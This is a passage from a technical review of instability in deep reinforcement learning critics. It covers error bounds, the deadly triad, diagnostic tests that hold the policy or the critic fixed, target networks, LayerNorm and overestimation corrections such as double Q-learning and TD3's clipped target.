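where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $C$ is a concentrability coefficient for states and actions. The approximation error $E^{\text{app}}$ remains even for the best weights the network could have. The statistical error $E^{\text{stat}}$ comes from limited data, and the optimisation error $E^{\text{opt}}$ comes from incomplete training. These are squared errors, so reducing the bound's main term by half means reducing their sum to a quarter. The last term is the influence of the starting point. With rewards up to 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, it takes about 2,000 rounds to fall below 1.

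A critic's training loss does not always measure these errors well. If the network being trained also produces the targets, part of the squared loss comes from randomness in the targets, which depends on the network's weights. Training can then lower the loss by making the next states' values less variable without making the estimates more accurate. The method in the review trains a second network on the same targets and subtracts its loss, which cancels the random part on average. Using a frozen target network also avoids this problem, because the randomness no longer depends on the weights being trained.

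For fitted Q-iteration, a batch version of value iteration, Jiao and colleagues state how fast the error falls as the number of samples $n$ per round increases. Apart from logarithmic factors and dependence between samples, the rate is

$$n^{-\beta/(4\beta + 2d + 2)}$$

Here $d$ is the number of state and action dimensions, and $\beta$ measures how smooth the targets are. With ten dimensions and $\beta = 1$, the exponent is $-1/26$, so halving the error takes $2^{26}$ (about 67 million) times as much data. Another analysis in the review has a better rate under different assumptions. At that rate, halving the error for a ten-dimensional state would take about 4,100 times as much data.

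These results assume conditions that ordinary training rarely meets. The theorem for fitted Q-iteration assumes a new independent batch in every round, whereas DQN reuses its replay buffer. It also assumes that training finds the best possible fit, that the targets are equally smooth in every round, and that $C$ is finite. The result for policy iteration requires the errors to be small in all rounds at once, for the policies that the algorithm produces. Each policy depends on earlier data, so accuracy for one policy chosen in advance is not enough.

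The smoothness assumption has some theoretical support in control problems with continuous random noise. In *Deep Q-Learning on Hölder Spaces*, Qi (2026) proves that the noise smooths the targets with respect to the state, but not the action. As the time between decisions shrinks, this smoothing weakens and larger networks are needed. The theorem covers only the targets, and Qi does not claim that Q-learning with replay and gradient updates converges.

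Kolomeytsev (2026), in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, divides the error of each round more finely. In deep V-learning, a network estimates state values, and the agent chooses actions by combining these values with a model that predicts the next state. The analysis separates six sources of error:

| Error | Source | When it vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting | the network does not match its average target | enough data, a suitable network and complete training |
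| Transition reuse | stored outcomes take the place of new ones | the agent uses each new outcome only once |
| Target construction | targets rely on an outdated network or a predicted next state | targets use the current target network and the observed next state |
| Replay | stored actions come from older policies | the data match the current policy |
| Action selection | the agent's scores for actions differ from those under the frozen network | exact predictions and no change in the network during the round |
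| Exploration | random actions lower the average target | the agent always acts greedily |

The last error remains even with unlimited data and perfect training. If the agent acts randomly in 10 per cent of steps, and a random action in a given state is worth 2 less on average than the best one, every target for that state is too low by 0.2. The network then learns the value of behaviour that includes exploration, but a greedy update requires the value of the best action.

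The bound is a weighted sum of the six errors across rounds. It applies to tasks with at most $H$ steps, and only the last $H-1$ updates of the target network affect it, because each step of an episode brings the end one step closer. The weights still grow quickly with $H$. If one dataset covers all stages of an episode, the total weight on average squared error grows at least as fast as $H^{2.5}$ when there is little discounting and training lasts at least $H-1$ updates. Sampling each stage separately can reduce this growth to $H^2$.

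### Action gaps

An error in the action values changes the greedy policy only if it reverses the order of two actions. General bounds are looser because they allow for any error to change the chosen action. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the next best. In state A of the two-state problem the gap is 0.8, so action-value errors below 0.4 do not change the greedy policy. For errors just below 0.4, the bound $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ still allows a loss of almost 8.

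Kolomeytsev uses this observation to improve the estimate of the action-selection error. Suppose the share of states with a gap smaller than $x$ is at most proportional to $x^\kappa$. An error of size $\Lambda$ in the action scores can change the chosen action only in states where the gap is below about $2\Lambda$, and the resulting loss is at most about $2\Lambda$. The root mean square of this loss over all states gives an action-selection error of order $\Lambda^{1+\kappa/2}$. With $\kappa = 1$, reducing the score error by a factor of 100 reduces the action-selection error by a factor of 1,000. A one-step example proves that the exponent cannot be improved.

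The result depends on few states having nearly equal actions. It also reduces only one of the six errors, and another example in the paper shows that a lasting error in the action scores can keep the policy from becoming optimal. The full convergence result applies to a version of the algorithm that can restart a simulator in chosen states, draws new data for every update and knows the exact action scores. For training with a replay buffer, the theorem instead states which errors must shrink.

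### Applying the bounds to a training run

The inequality for a single round can be turned around to give a minimum size for the errors. If the value of some state drops by $D$ when the new policy replaces the old one, then

$$\delta + 2\gamma\varepsilon \ge (1-\gamma)D$$

An experimenter can estimate $D$ without knowing the optimal policy, by running both policies from the same state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a drop of 30, the right-hand side is 0.3. If the improvement step was exact, the critic was wrong by at least 0.15 somewhere, which is small for values that can reach 100. A sudden collapse therefore does not require a large critic error.

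Another test is to lower the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, which reduces $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ from 10,000 to 400. If training then becomes stable, accumulated error is a plausible cause of the earlier instability. The evidence is weak, however, because a lower discount factor also makes the values smaller and easier to learn, and it changes which policy is optimal.

The bounds do not show whether the errors will stay small. They treat $\varepsilon$ as a fixed limit, but with a neural network the error depends on the policy and the data, which change in every round. In the experiment by Fujimoto and colleagues, the critic diverged only when the policy was learning from it, and no bound with a constant $\varepsilon$ describes that feedback. The bounds also do not show whether a policy is cycling or has settled at a poor level.

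Evaluation and improvement errors enter the bound only as the sum $\delta + 2\gamma\varepsilon$, so the same drop in value could come from an inaccurate critic or from an actor that fails to follow an accurate one. Telling these apart requires an experiment that holds one step fixed while testing the other.

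## Testing policy evaluation with the policy held fixed

An experimenter can test whether the critic can fail even when the policy doesn't change by fixing the policy, continuing to train the critic, and comparing its predictions with the policy's actual returns. If the predictions drift away from the returns, policy evaluation is failing on its own. If they settle close to the returns, the critic can evaluate this policy, and the failure in the full run depends on the policy changing.

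### Running the test

The test starts from a checkpoint saved shortly before the failure, containing all networks, the optimiser state and the replay buffer. The experimenter freezes the actor and changes nothing else. DQN has no actor, so a frozen copy of the network has to choose the actions. The critic then trains toward $r + \gamma Q_{\theta'}(s', \pi(s'))$, where $\pi$ is the greedy policy of the frozen copy.

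To estimate the true values, the experimenter picks a few hundred states and actions, runs the frozen policy several times from each, and averages the discounted returns. This requires a simulator that can restart from a stored state. Without one, the experimenter can test only the states and actions that the policy reaches in ordinary episodes. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, stopping a run after 460 steps changes its discounted return by at most 1. If returns from the same starting point have a standard deviation of 10, averaging 100 of them leaves a standard error of 1. The returns must also include whatever the critic predicts, such as the entropy bonus in SAC.

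The average signed error shows whether the critic is too optimistic, and the average absolute error shows how accurate it is. Both are worth plotting against the number of critic updates, separately for states from the replay buffer and states that the frozen policy visits. If evaluation fails, the experimenter can repeat the test, changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Likely cause if the error now stays small |
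|---|---|
| fresh data from the frozen policy in place of the replay buffer | off-policy data |
| the same fresh data, with observed returns as targets | bootstrapping |
| a larger network, or a table if the problem is small enough | function approximation |
| a smaller step size | updates that overshoot |

Observed returns come second because those in a replay buffer belong to older policies. Passing the test shows only that the critic can evaluate one policy, so the test should cover several checkpoints. The fixed-policy half of the hopping-robot experiment was such a test.

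### Bellman error and evaluation error

Running extra episodes is expensive, and the critic's training loss is available for free. The loss is closely related to the Bellman error, the difference between an estimate and its own bootstrapped target:

$$\epsilon(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma Q(s',a') \,\right]$$

The true values have a Bellman error of zero everywhere. For any other estimate, let $\Delta$ be the evaluation error, $Q - Q_\pi$. Substituting $Q_\pi + \Delta$ for $Q$ gives

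$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(s',a')\right]$$

Errors with the same sign in successive states largely cancel in the Bellman error. In the two-state problem with states A and B, the optimal policy's values are 18 and 20. A critic that predicts 28 and 30 is wrong by 10 in both states, but its Bellman error is only 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 10 in every state would produce a Bellman error of 0.1.

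*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) proves that the Bellman error only loosely constrains the evaluation error. Under the policy's own state distribution, the average size of the evaluation error is between $1/(1+\gamma)$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$ times that of the Bellman error. At $\gamma = 0.99$, if the Bellman error has an average size of 1, the average size of the evaluation error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

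When the data are incomplete, satisfying the Bellman equation on them no longer guarantees accurate value estimates. Suppose all rewards are zero, so the true values are zero, and the data contain a single step from one state to another. Estimates of $C$ for the first state and $C/\gamma$ for the second satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on this dataset for any number $C$.

The researchers tested both effects on five simulated robots, using a fixed policy from a fully trained TD3 agent. They collected data with that policy and with noisier versions of it, and measured true values by running the policy. They trained estimates with two methods. Bellman residual minimisation adjusts the estimate and its target together to make the Bellman error small. Fitted Q-evaluation adjusts only the estimate and takes its targets from a periodically updated copy, as DQN does. For the humanoid robot, the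 table gives the mean squared Bellman error, and the evaluation error as a fraction of the average true value.

| Noise in the data | Residual minimisation: Bellman error | Residual minimisation: evaluation error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: evaluation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

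With the noisiest data, the critic trained by residual minimisation had a Bellman error almost 7,000 times smaller than the other critic's but an evaluation error six times larger, so choosing the critic with the lower Bellman error would have meant choosing the less accurate one.

Fujimoto and colleagues found that, on data from the policy itself, the Bellman error correlated strongly with the evaluation error among critics trained by the same algorithm. It can therefore help to compare such critics, but it cannot rank different algorithms or show that a critic trained on a replay buffer is accurate. The loss of fitted Q-evaluation was no better than the Bellman error at indicating accuracy.

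### How the deadly triad makes evaluation diverge

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy give an example with two states, whose values are estimated as $w$ and $2w$, and rewards of zero. Training only on the first state changes $w$ in proportion to $(2\gamma - 1)w$, so $w$ diverges for $\gamma$ above 1/2. Comparing the estimates with measured returns under a frozen policy would reveal the failure immediately, because every return is 0.

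Removing any one part of the deadly triad would prevent the divergence. Using a table instead of function approximation would leave the second state's estimate unchanged, using observed returns instead of bootstrapping would give a target of 0, and using on-policy instead of off-policy data would include enough updates at the second state to keep the estimates from diverging.

How many of those updates are enough depends on the discount factor. Suppose the second state always leads back to itself. Its estimate is $2w$, its target is $2\gamma w$, and its estimate changes twice as fast as $w$, so an update there changes $w$ in proportion to $-4(1-\gamma)w$. If a share $p$ of the updates uses the first state, the average change is proportional to

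$$\left[\, p\,(2\gamma - 1) - 4(1-p)(1-\gamma) \,\right] w$$

With equal shares this is $(6\gamma - 5)w/2$, so $w$ diverges for $\gamma$ above 5/6. At $\gamma = 0.9$, it diverges if the first state makes up more than a third of the data. At $\gamma = 0.99$, 4 per cent is enough. As the discount factor approaches 1, updates from the second state barely move $w$ back towards zero, so the data have to match the policy's own state distribution much more closely to prevent divergence.

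Learning diverges in the same way on a larger problem by Leemon Baird. Patterson, White and White (2021) point out in *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* that this happens even when both the evaluated policy and the policy that collects the data stay fixed.

The usual bootstrapped update, temporal-difference (TD) learning, is vulnerable to instability because it does not follow the gradient of any known objective. Gradient-TD methods instead minimise the projected Bellman error, the part of the Bellman error that the model can represent, by following its gradient. With linear models, they converge when trained on off-policy data. However, they require a second set of weights, and Patterson and colleagues report that practitioners tend to prefer ordinary TD with heuristics. More recently, *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian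 Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves convergence for one of these methods when it uses eligibility traces, which let each update also adjust the estimates of recently visited states.

Policy evaluation can converge to the wrong values. Patterson and colleagues cite an example by Zico Kolter in which the solution with the smallest projected Bellman error has an arbitrarily large evaluation error, because the data weight the states badly.

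### When a deep Q update contracts

A neural network has too many weights for the calculation above, but the same reasoning works on its outputs. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, approximate the effect of one small update on the whole list of action values:

$$Q_{\text{new}} \approx Q + \alpha K D\,(TQ - Q)$$

Here $TQ$ contains the bootstrapped targets, and the diagonal matrix $D$ contains the share $\rho_i$ of each state–action pair $i$ in the data. The entry $K_{ij}$ is the inner product of the network's gradients at pairs $i$ and $j$. It measures how far an update at $j$ moves the estimate at $i$. If the estimates are stored in a table, the off-diagonal entries of $K$ are zero. The three parts of the triad thus appear separately, with function approximation in $K$, off-policy data in $D$ and bootstrapping in $T$.

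The update brings any two sets of estimates closer together, and so converges when repeated, if every pair $i$ satisfies

$$\alpha K_{ii}\rho_i < 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1+\gamma)\sum_{j \neq i} |K_{ij}|\,\rho_j < (1-\gamma)\,K_{ii}\,\rho_i$$

The first condition prevents overshooting. For the second, consider two sets of estimates that differ by at most 1. Training on pair $i$ reduces their difference there by at least $\alpha(1-\gamma)K_{ii}\rho_i$. Training on the other pairs can increase it by up to $\alpha(1+\gamma)\sum_{j \neq i}|K_{ij}|\rho_j$, since the estimates and their targets may differ in opposite directions. The second condition requires the reduction to be larger than the increase. Achiam and colleagues state the result for the greedy target of Q-learning, but the argument is the same for a fixed policy.

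At $\gamma = 0.99$, the condition allows all other pairs together to have at most 0.5 per cent of the influence that a pair has on itself. In the two-state example with equal data, the second state has twice the influence on the first that the first has on itself. Achiam and colleagues call the condition extremely restrictive. Meeting it guarantees convergence, but a network that violates it may still converge. The proof also assumes that $K$ stays constant, but $K$ changes as a neural network learns.

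The formula is more useful for finding causes. Training may fail because the step size is so large that the approximation breaks down, because updates overshoot, because the network generalises too strongly, or because the data lack important state-action pairs. The last two can reinforce each other. A network that generalises strongly raises the values of pairs missing from the data, bootstrapping passes these values to pairs in the data, and generalisation then raises the missing ones again. The researchers built an algorithm that cancels the generalisation within each batch. It was stable on simulated robots without target networks, but required a lot of computation.

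### Two studies of Q-learning from 2018 and 2019

Two older studies measured how often these problems occur in practice. Both ran Q-learning, whose target takes the maximum over actions, so they tested evaluation together with greedy improvement.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested 336 settings on the Atari games, combining four kinds of target, three return lengths, seven replay settings and four network sizes. Unbounded divergence never occurred, but soft divergence occurred in 61 per cent of the runs with plain Q-learning. This method uses the network being trained both to choose the next action and to estimate its value.

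Inverse double Q-learning chooses the action with the delayed copy of the network and values it with the current network. This counteracts overestimation but keeps the immediate feedback from the network to its own targets, and 33 per cent of its runs diverged softly. The two variants that value the action with the delayed copy were the most stable. In one of them, double Q-learning, about 10 per cent of runs diverged softly. Overestimation and immediate feedback therefore both contributed to the divergence.

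| Change | Soft divergence, plain Q-learning | Soft divergence, double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| from 1-step to 10-step returns | fell from 94% to 21% | also fell |
| from small to larger networks | rose from 53% to 67% | stayed near 10% |
| from uniform to strongly prioritised replay | rose from 52% to 77% | rose from 2% to 23% |

Multi-step returns help because the target gives the bootstrapped estimate less weight. Prioritised replay trains more often on steps with large errors, which moves the data further from the policy's state distribution. The effect of network size contradicted the researchers' expectation that larger networks would behave more like tables, but the best-scoring settings still used the larger networks.

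Runs with soft divergence usually scored low, but not always. In some plain Q-learning runs, the agent played reasonably well even though its estimates were around 1,000, ten times the possible maximum. Those estimates were still roughly in the right order.

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) used eight small problems, including mazes and a pendulum, for which they could compute the exact optimal values. They replaced parts of Q-learning with exact calculations, or oracles. The most idealised version trained on every state and action with exact targets, so only the network's approximation could cause errors. Other versions added random samples and then a replay buffer.

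Divergence occurred in 0.9 per cent of their experiments with function approximation. This figure is not comparable with the 61 per cent for plain Q-learning on Atari, because all of their algorithms fitted the network to one fixed set of targets before computing the next, much as Q-learning with a target network does.

Approximation error mattered mainly for small networks. These often ended far from the best solution they could represent, probably because a bootstrapped method has to represent all the intermediate value functions as well as the final one. Large networks did better even though they overfitted more. Too many gradient steps per sample also reduced performance.

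To isolate the effect of moving targets, Fu and colleagues slowed the targets down by averaging them with earlier ones. The fastest targets usually gave the quickest learning and the best final result, and slower ones helped only the two smallest networks, and only slightly. They also found almost no correlation between performance and how much the training data shifted between rounds. Prioritised sampling caused some of the largest shifts, yet performed well. The best distributions spread the data widely over states and actions, and data from the current policy were not always preferable.

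These results count against the common explanation that Q-learning is unstable because its targets and data keep changing. They also count against a simple version of the loop analysis in which any policy change is enough to disturb evaluation. Change seems to do harm only when combined with approximation or sampling errors. But the evidence is limited to small problems, and the tests of moving targets and shifting data left out sampling error. In the hopping-robot experiment, where the critic learned from a replay buffer, fast-changing targets did cause divergence once the policy was learning too.

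Linear models can diverge without bound even if every state and action appears in the data, contrary to a conclusion in an appendix of the study. In the two-state example with equal data from both states, each complete fit of the model to its targets multiplies $w$ by $6\gamma/5$, so $w$ diverges for $\gamma$ above 5/6.

### What target networks can and cannot stabilise

The same calculation shows that a target network does not always help, since copying the weights less often only slows the divergence. *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) proves that a well-chosen copying interval can guarantee convergence even for nonlinear models and off-policy data, but only under additional conditions.

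Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025), in *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, explain which conditions matter when the model is linear and the policy fixed. Let $\Sigma$ be the average product of a state–action pair's features with each other, $\Sigma'$ the average product of its features with those of the next pair, and $b$ the average product of its features with the reward. All the methods try to solve the same equations for the weights $\theta$:

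$$(\Sigma - \gamma\Sigma')\,\theta = b$$

They start from some $\theta$ and repeatedly add a correction $M\left(b - (\Sigma - \gamma\Sigma')\theta\right)$. The methods differ only in the matrix $M$:

| Method | M |
|---|---|
| TD | $\alpha I$ |
| target network copied every $t$ updates | $\alpha \sum_{i=0}^{t-1}(I - \alpha\Sigma)^i$ |
| fitted Q-iteration (complete fitting to each target) | $\Sigma^{-1}$ |

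This way of dividing a linear system is called matrix splitting, and $M$ is called a preconditioner. A larger $t$ moves the method from TD toward fitted Q-iteration. Wu and colleagues show that either of these two methods can converge while the other diverges, so a larger $t$ does not always make the method more stable.

Changing a sign in the two-state example shows that fitting each target more closely can cause divergence. Let the estimates be $w$ and $-2w$, with training only on the first state and $\gamma = 0.9$. A TD update with step size 0.1 multiplies $w$ by 0.72, so $w$ converges to the correct value of 0. Fitting each target completely multiplies $w$ by −1.8, so $w$ diverges with alternating signs. With a target network, $w$ still converges if the weights are copied every 11 updates, but not if they are copied every 12.

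For the opposite case, let the estimates be $w + 0.1u$ and $2w$, where $u$ is a second weight. With equal data and $\gamma = 0.99$, TD diverges for every step size. But the two weights can represent any pair of values, so fitting each target completely reproduces it exactly. The largest error then falls by 1 per cent with each new target, as it would if the values were stored in a table.

This second model is over-parameterised, meaning that it has enough independent weights to fit every state–action pair. Over-parameterisation alone does not stabilise TD. That requires a stronger property, such as orthogonal features, with which training on one pair leaves all others unchanged. Che and colleagues proved in 2024 that target networks and over-parameterisation together stabilise off-policy evaluation with linear models, under several assumptions about the features and the data. Wu and colleagues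 confirmed that the combination is important but corrected the earlier conditions for TD. They also showed that if some features are redundant, more updates toward each target can cause divergence unless the step size is reduced. A frozen-policy test should therefore try both shorter and longer copying intervals.

Another remedy is to limit the targets. Chen, Clarke and Maguluri (2023) prove in *Target Network and Truncation Overcome the Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* that linear Q-learning remains stable if it uses a target network and truncates the next state's value at $\pm 1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest value possible with rewards up to 1. The remaining error depends on how well the model can represent the truncated targets, and it can be large. In the original two-state example with equal data and $\gamma = 0.9$, repeatedly fitting the model completely to truncated targets eventually brings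 any positive $w$ to 5.4. The estimates are then 5.4 and 10.8, but both true values are 0.

A target network by itself steadies the updates but does not change the solutions they can approach. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes this point for a related class of models. If the solution is inaccurate, the cause is the features or the data, and changing how often the target network is updated will not correct it.

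### Normalisation in place of a target network

Recent work suggests that a suitable network architecture can make target networks unnecessary. Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) prove in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* that TD converges with LayerNorm and a penalty on large weights if the network is wide enough, even with off-policy data and without a target network or replay buffer. LayerNorm rescales the activations in a layer to have a mean of zero and a fixed overall size.

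In the two-state example, the weight $w$ grows because the second state's feature is twice as large as the first's. If both features had length 1, an update at the first state would change $w$ in proportion to $(\gamma - 1)w$, which always points toward zero.

LayerNorm keeps the length of the final features at or below 1, whichever policy collected the data. If the current pair's features have length $x$, the destabilising part of an update is at most $\gamma x$ and the stabilising part is $x^2$. The difference $\gamma x - x^2$ reaches its maximum of $\gamma^2/4$ at $x = \gamma/2$. A penalty on the last layer's weights slightly stronger than $\gamma^2/4$ removes this remaining instability. The network's nonlinearity is a second source of instability, which shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the network's width.

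The penalty pulls the weights, and with them the estimates, toward zero, so Gallici and colleagues recommend using it sparingly. On Baird's problem, LayerNorm provided most of the stability and the penalty alone made little difference. In all their other experiments, LayerNorm was sufficient. The theorem guarantees convergence to a point where the average update is zero, but the values there may still be inaccurate.

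They built a version of Q-learning on this result, called PQN, which has no target network and collects data from many copies of the environment at once. With slightly more data, it matched the median Atari score of Rainbow, a much more complex descendant of DQN, in about a fiftieth of the computing time. Removing LayerNorm made it clearly worse. PQN trains on recent data, which keeps its updates closer to the current policy than DQN's, but a variant with a replay buffer of a million steps reached the same final performance. In 2018, a delayed copy of the network was the most effective protection against soft divergence that van Hasselt and colleagues tested, and PQN shows that Q-learning can work on the same games without one. It reached human-level scores in 40 of the 57 games and fell short mainly in games where rewards are hard to find, which the researchers attribute to its simple method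 of exploration.

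## Testing policy improvement with the value estimates held fixed

Policy improvement can fail even with a critic that passes the frozen-policy test. The actor may not find the actions the critic rates highest, or it may find them but get lower returns than the critic predicts. To tell these failures apart, an experimenter can freeze the critic, improve the policy against it as far as possible, and measure the returns of the resulting actions.

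### Running the test

The experimenter loads a checkpoint, freezes the critic $Q$ and keeps a copy of the current policy $\pi$. A second copy of the actor then trains against the frozen critic until the average estimated value of its actions stops rising. For a few hundred stored states, the experimenter also searches directly for the action with the highest estimated value. With discrete actions, this only requires picking the largest estimate. If actions are continuous, the experimenter can sample a few thousand per state and improve the best of them by gradient ascent on $Q$.

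The actor's shortfall in a state is the difference between the highest rating and the rating of its own action:

$$\Delta(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - Q(s,\pi(s))$$

Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions*, use this quantity to measure how far an actor's actions fall short of the ones its critic rates highest. If the shortfall is large for the original actor but small for the retrained copy, the original needed more updates. If the retrained copy still has a large shortfall, it is stuck at a local maximum or cannot represent the best actions. For SAC, the comparison has to include the randomness bonus, because SAC's actor should not always take the highest-rated action.

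To check whether the highest-rated actions are better, the experimenter restarts the simulator in each state, takes the action found by the search once, and then follows $\pi$. The critic estimates the return from this same behaviour. The measured gain is the average return minus the return from taking $\pi$'s own action in the same state. If $\pi$ already takes the highest-rated actions, the experimenter can compare them with lower-rated ones.

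In state A of the two-state problem, staying is worth 0.8 less than moving. If the critic overestimates the value of staying by 0.9, switching from moving to staying has a predicted gain of 0.1 but a measured gain of −0.8. The actor correctly chooses the action with the higher estimated value, so the loss comes from the critic's error.

| Retrained actor finds the highest-rated actions | These actions are really better | Likely cause of the failure |
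|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | the interaction of the two steps |
| yes | no | errors in the critic that improvement selects |
| no | yes | the actor or its training |
| no | no | both; a better actor alone would follow the critic's errors more closely |

### How improvement causes overestimation

The highest-rated actions often turn out worse than the critic estimated, even if its errors average to zero. Some estimates are too high and others too low, and policy improvement picks the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to pick one that is overestimated. Bootstrapping carries this error into the target for the preceding state, where picking the highest of several inaccurate estimates adds another positive error. Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz described this effect in 1993.

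If a state has ten equally good actions whose value estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the largest estimate is too high by about $1.54\sigma$ on average, even though the estimate for each action is correct on average. The excess grows slowly with the number of actions, from $0.56\sigma$ for two to $2.51\sigma$ for a hundred.

Now let every state have ten such actions, and let $b$ be the average bias of the estimates. The largest estimate in the next state is too high by $b + 1.54\sigma$, and the target multiplies this by $\gamma$. The bias stops growing when

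$$b = \gamma\,(b + 1.54\sigma), \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,1.54\sigma$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the bias settles near $152\sigma$. With rewards between 0 and 1, no true value exceeds 100, and errors with $\sigma = 0.1$ would eventually inflate every estimate by about 15.

This calculation assumes that episodes never end, that $\sigma$ stays constant and that all actions are equally good in every state. The bias is much smaller if one action is clearly better than the others. If two actions' values differ by $3\sigma$, a single maximum is too high by less than $0.01\sigma$.

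The calculation also assumes independent errors, but a network's errors for different actions in the same state are often similar. An error shared by all actions does not affect the choice of action. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.9 reduces it from $1.54\sigma$ to $0.49\sigma$ for one maximum, and from $152\sigma$ to $48\sigma$ in the long run.

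Overestimation can occur without random errors. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) fitted polynomials to the exact values of ten equally good actions, using different sample states for each action. The highest of the ten curves lay above the true value almost everywhere. They also proved a lower bound on the overestimation that does not assume independent errors. If the errors of $m$ equally good actions sum to zero and have a mean square of $C$, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. For ten actions, this is a third of the root-mean-square error.

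*Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) extends the analysis to sub-Gaussian errors, whose extreme values are no more likely than those of a normal distribution. It derives bounds on the overestimation in this case and counteracts it by lowering the targets according to their estimated variance.

A bias that is equal for all actions and states leaves the greedy policy unchanged. Overestimation is harmful when it varies across actions and states, because bootstrapping then spreads errors about which states are worth reaching.

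### Double Q-learning

Double Q-learning removes the bias by selecting and evaluating actions with separate estimates. The algorithm, which van Hasselt introduced in *Double Q-learning* (2010), trains two tables of values on separate experience. To update one table, it finds that table's highest-rated action in the next state but uses the other table's estimate of that action's value. In the example with ten equal actions, the other table's error for the selected action is zero on average, so the bias disappears.

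Van Hasselt tested Double Q-learning on roulette. The agent could choose among 170 bets, almost all with an expected loss of 5.3 cents per dollar, or stop playing for a reward of zero. After 100,000 rounds of updates with $\gamma = 0.95$, ordinary Q-learning valued every one-dollar bet at more than \$22, so a greedy agent would have kept gambling. Double Q-learning came close to the true values much sooner.

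Double DQN applies the idea to neural networks, using the target network as the second estimate. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN overestimated values in all 49 Atari games they tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell when its estimates began to rise sharply. Double DQN changed only the target, and the median score rose from 93.5 to 114.7 per cent of human performance. It was also much more stable with the same network and training settings, which suggests that the fall in scores came from the selection of errors rather than the general instability of off-policy learning. Overestimation was not always harmful, since DQN played Pong optimally despite it.

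The target network is a delayed copy of the current one, so the two share many errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) compared predictions with discounted returns on 57 Atari games and found that Double DQN still overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where the agents found no rewards. Such a comparison has to compute returns from the same clipped rewards as training, because those are the returns the network learns to predict.

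Their own algorithm trains two value functions as separate outputs of one network, each using the other in its targets. It reduced overestimation in 42 games and outperformed Double DQN in 47, with an aggregate score 31 per cent higher. It also makes half as many gradient updates as Double DQN, but Double DQN did not improve when its own updates were halved.

Separating the value functions further reduced the bias but did not improve the scores. With two entirely separate networks, the estimates were often too low, and the advantage over Double DQN shrank to 23 per cent. Giving each network its own replay buffer lowered the estimates again and substantially harmed performance on a subset of 11 games. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that reducing overestimation does not necessarily improve play, because the changes that reduce it also affect how well the networks learn.

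### Clipped double Q-learning and underestimation

An actor that follows the critic's gradient also exploits the critic's positive errors, although it never computes a maximum. Fujimoto and colleagues proved this for small actor updates under mild assumptions, and measured clear overestimation on two simulated robots. The Double DQN target helped little, because the actor changes so slowly that the current and delayed networks are nearly the same. Training two separate actor-critic pairs reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

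TD3 therefore uses the smaller of two critics' estimates. If the actor in the ten-action example chooses the action that the first critic rates highest, that critic overestimates the action's value by $1.54\sigma$ on average, while an independent second critic is right on average. The smaller of the two estimates is too low by only about $0.05\sigma$ on average, which grows to $4.7\sigma$ after repeated backups at $\gamma = 0.99$.

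The correction works this well only while the actor exploits the first critic. With a fixed policy that doesn't depend on either critic, the smaller of two independent estimates is too low by $0.56\sigma$, and repeated backups increase this error to $56\sigma$. Underestimation in a frozen-policy test of TD3 or SAC may therefore come from the clipped target. In practice, the critics share targets and data, so their errors are not independent and both the correction and the underestimation are weaker.

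Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much clipping contributes by removing or replacing it while keeping TD3's other features. The table gives returns at the end of training, averaged over ten runs.

| Critic target | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clipped double Q-learning (TD3) | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| single critic | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| double Q-learning | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
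| Double DQN variant | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |

Clipping greatly improved the results on three robots and slightly worsened them on HalfCheetah. The researchers much prefer underestimation to overestimation, because the policy avoids actions whose values are underestimated and so does not spread those errors.

*On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) shows, however, that with approximation errors, double Q-learning can settle at any of several non-optimal sets of values, mainly because of underestimation. For example, if two actions are worth 1 and 0, and the estimate used for selection ranks the worse one higher in 20 per cent of cases, the value of the state is too low by 0.2 on average.

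Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty can also reverse the ranking of actions. Suppose one action is worth 10 with an uncertainty of 1, and another is worth 12 with an uncertainty of 4. Subtracting half the uncertainty keeps the better action ahead, 10 to 9.5, but subtracting all of it puts the worse one ahead, 9 to 8. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this reversal and notes that it suppresses exploration.

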